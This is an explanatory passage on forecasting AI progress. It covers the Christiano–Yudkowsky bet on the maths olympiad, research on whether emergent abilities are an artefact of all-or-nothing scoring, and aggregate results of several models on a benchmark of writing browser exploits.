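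Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a test of their views, because both expect similar things until late in AI development. They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level by the 2025 contest and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. By those numbers, the result favours Yudkowsky's view by about two to one, which is weak evidence about progress in general.

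Mythos Preview doesn't settle the argument either. Its general capabilities fit Christiano's view, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on the ECI, slightly above the estimate for Mythos Preview. Its ability to write exploits fits Yudkowsky's view better, because earlier models could rarely write exploits that take full control of a program. Whether that ability appeared suddenly depends on how one measures it.

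### Do sudden abilities come from the metric?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then suddenly rose.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in language models' scores come from scoring rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer. Under such a rule, every token of a long answer has to be right. If errors are independent and a model's accuracy on each token of a five-token answer improves from 40% to 60% to 80%, the average number of correct tokens rises steadily from 2 to 3 to 4. The share of fully correct answers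 goes from 1% to 8% to 33%, so the same improvement looks sudden.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Across GPT-3 models of different sizes, arithmetic performance improved smoothly with size when it was scored by the number of wrong digits instead of whether the entire answer was right. Larger test sets also showed that the small models' scores were not exactly zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The paper also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by using a suitably strict scoring rule.

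Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench show a similar contrast for hacking. The benchmark gives models 41 real weaknesses in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and records how many of 16 stages they reach on the way to a full exploit. Anthropic reports these results:

| Model | Average stages reached, out of 16 | Full exploits in 410 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 5.6 | 2 |
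| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 10.8 | 132 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 10.1 | 99 |

The averages come from the half of the attempts in which the software told the model to continue if it gave up early. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the average number of stages nearly doubled, while the number of full exploits rose about fiftyfold. Even the increase in stages, the smoother measure, is a large gain for two months.

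Wei replied to Schaeffer and colleagues that people often care about the result that all-or-nothing scoring measures. An answer to a sum is useless if one digit is wrong, and an attacker needs an exploit that works. A smoother measure may explain a jump afterwards, but the jump matters just as much to the people it affects.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found jumps that the scoring rule doesn't explain. They tracked models of several sizes throughout training. On some tests, including MMLU, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The same threshold appeared when the researchers used smoother scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore explains many sudden abilities, but not all.

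A smooth measure helps forecasters only if they can use it to predict the result they care about. OpenAI once did this when it predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024 that this is harder for multiple-choice tests. A model can give the correct option a higher probability than before and still choose a wrong one, if the wrong one's probability rises even more. Forecasters would therefore have to predict the probabilities of all the options, which are much less regular than the loss.
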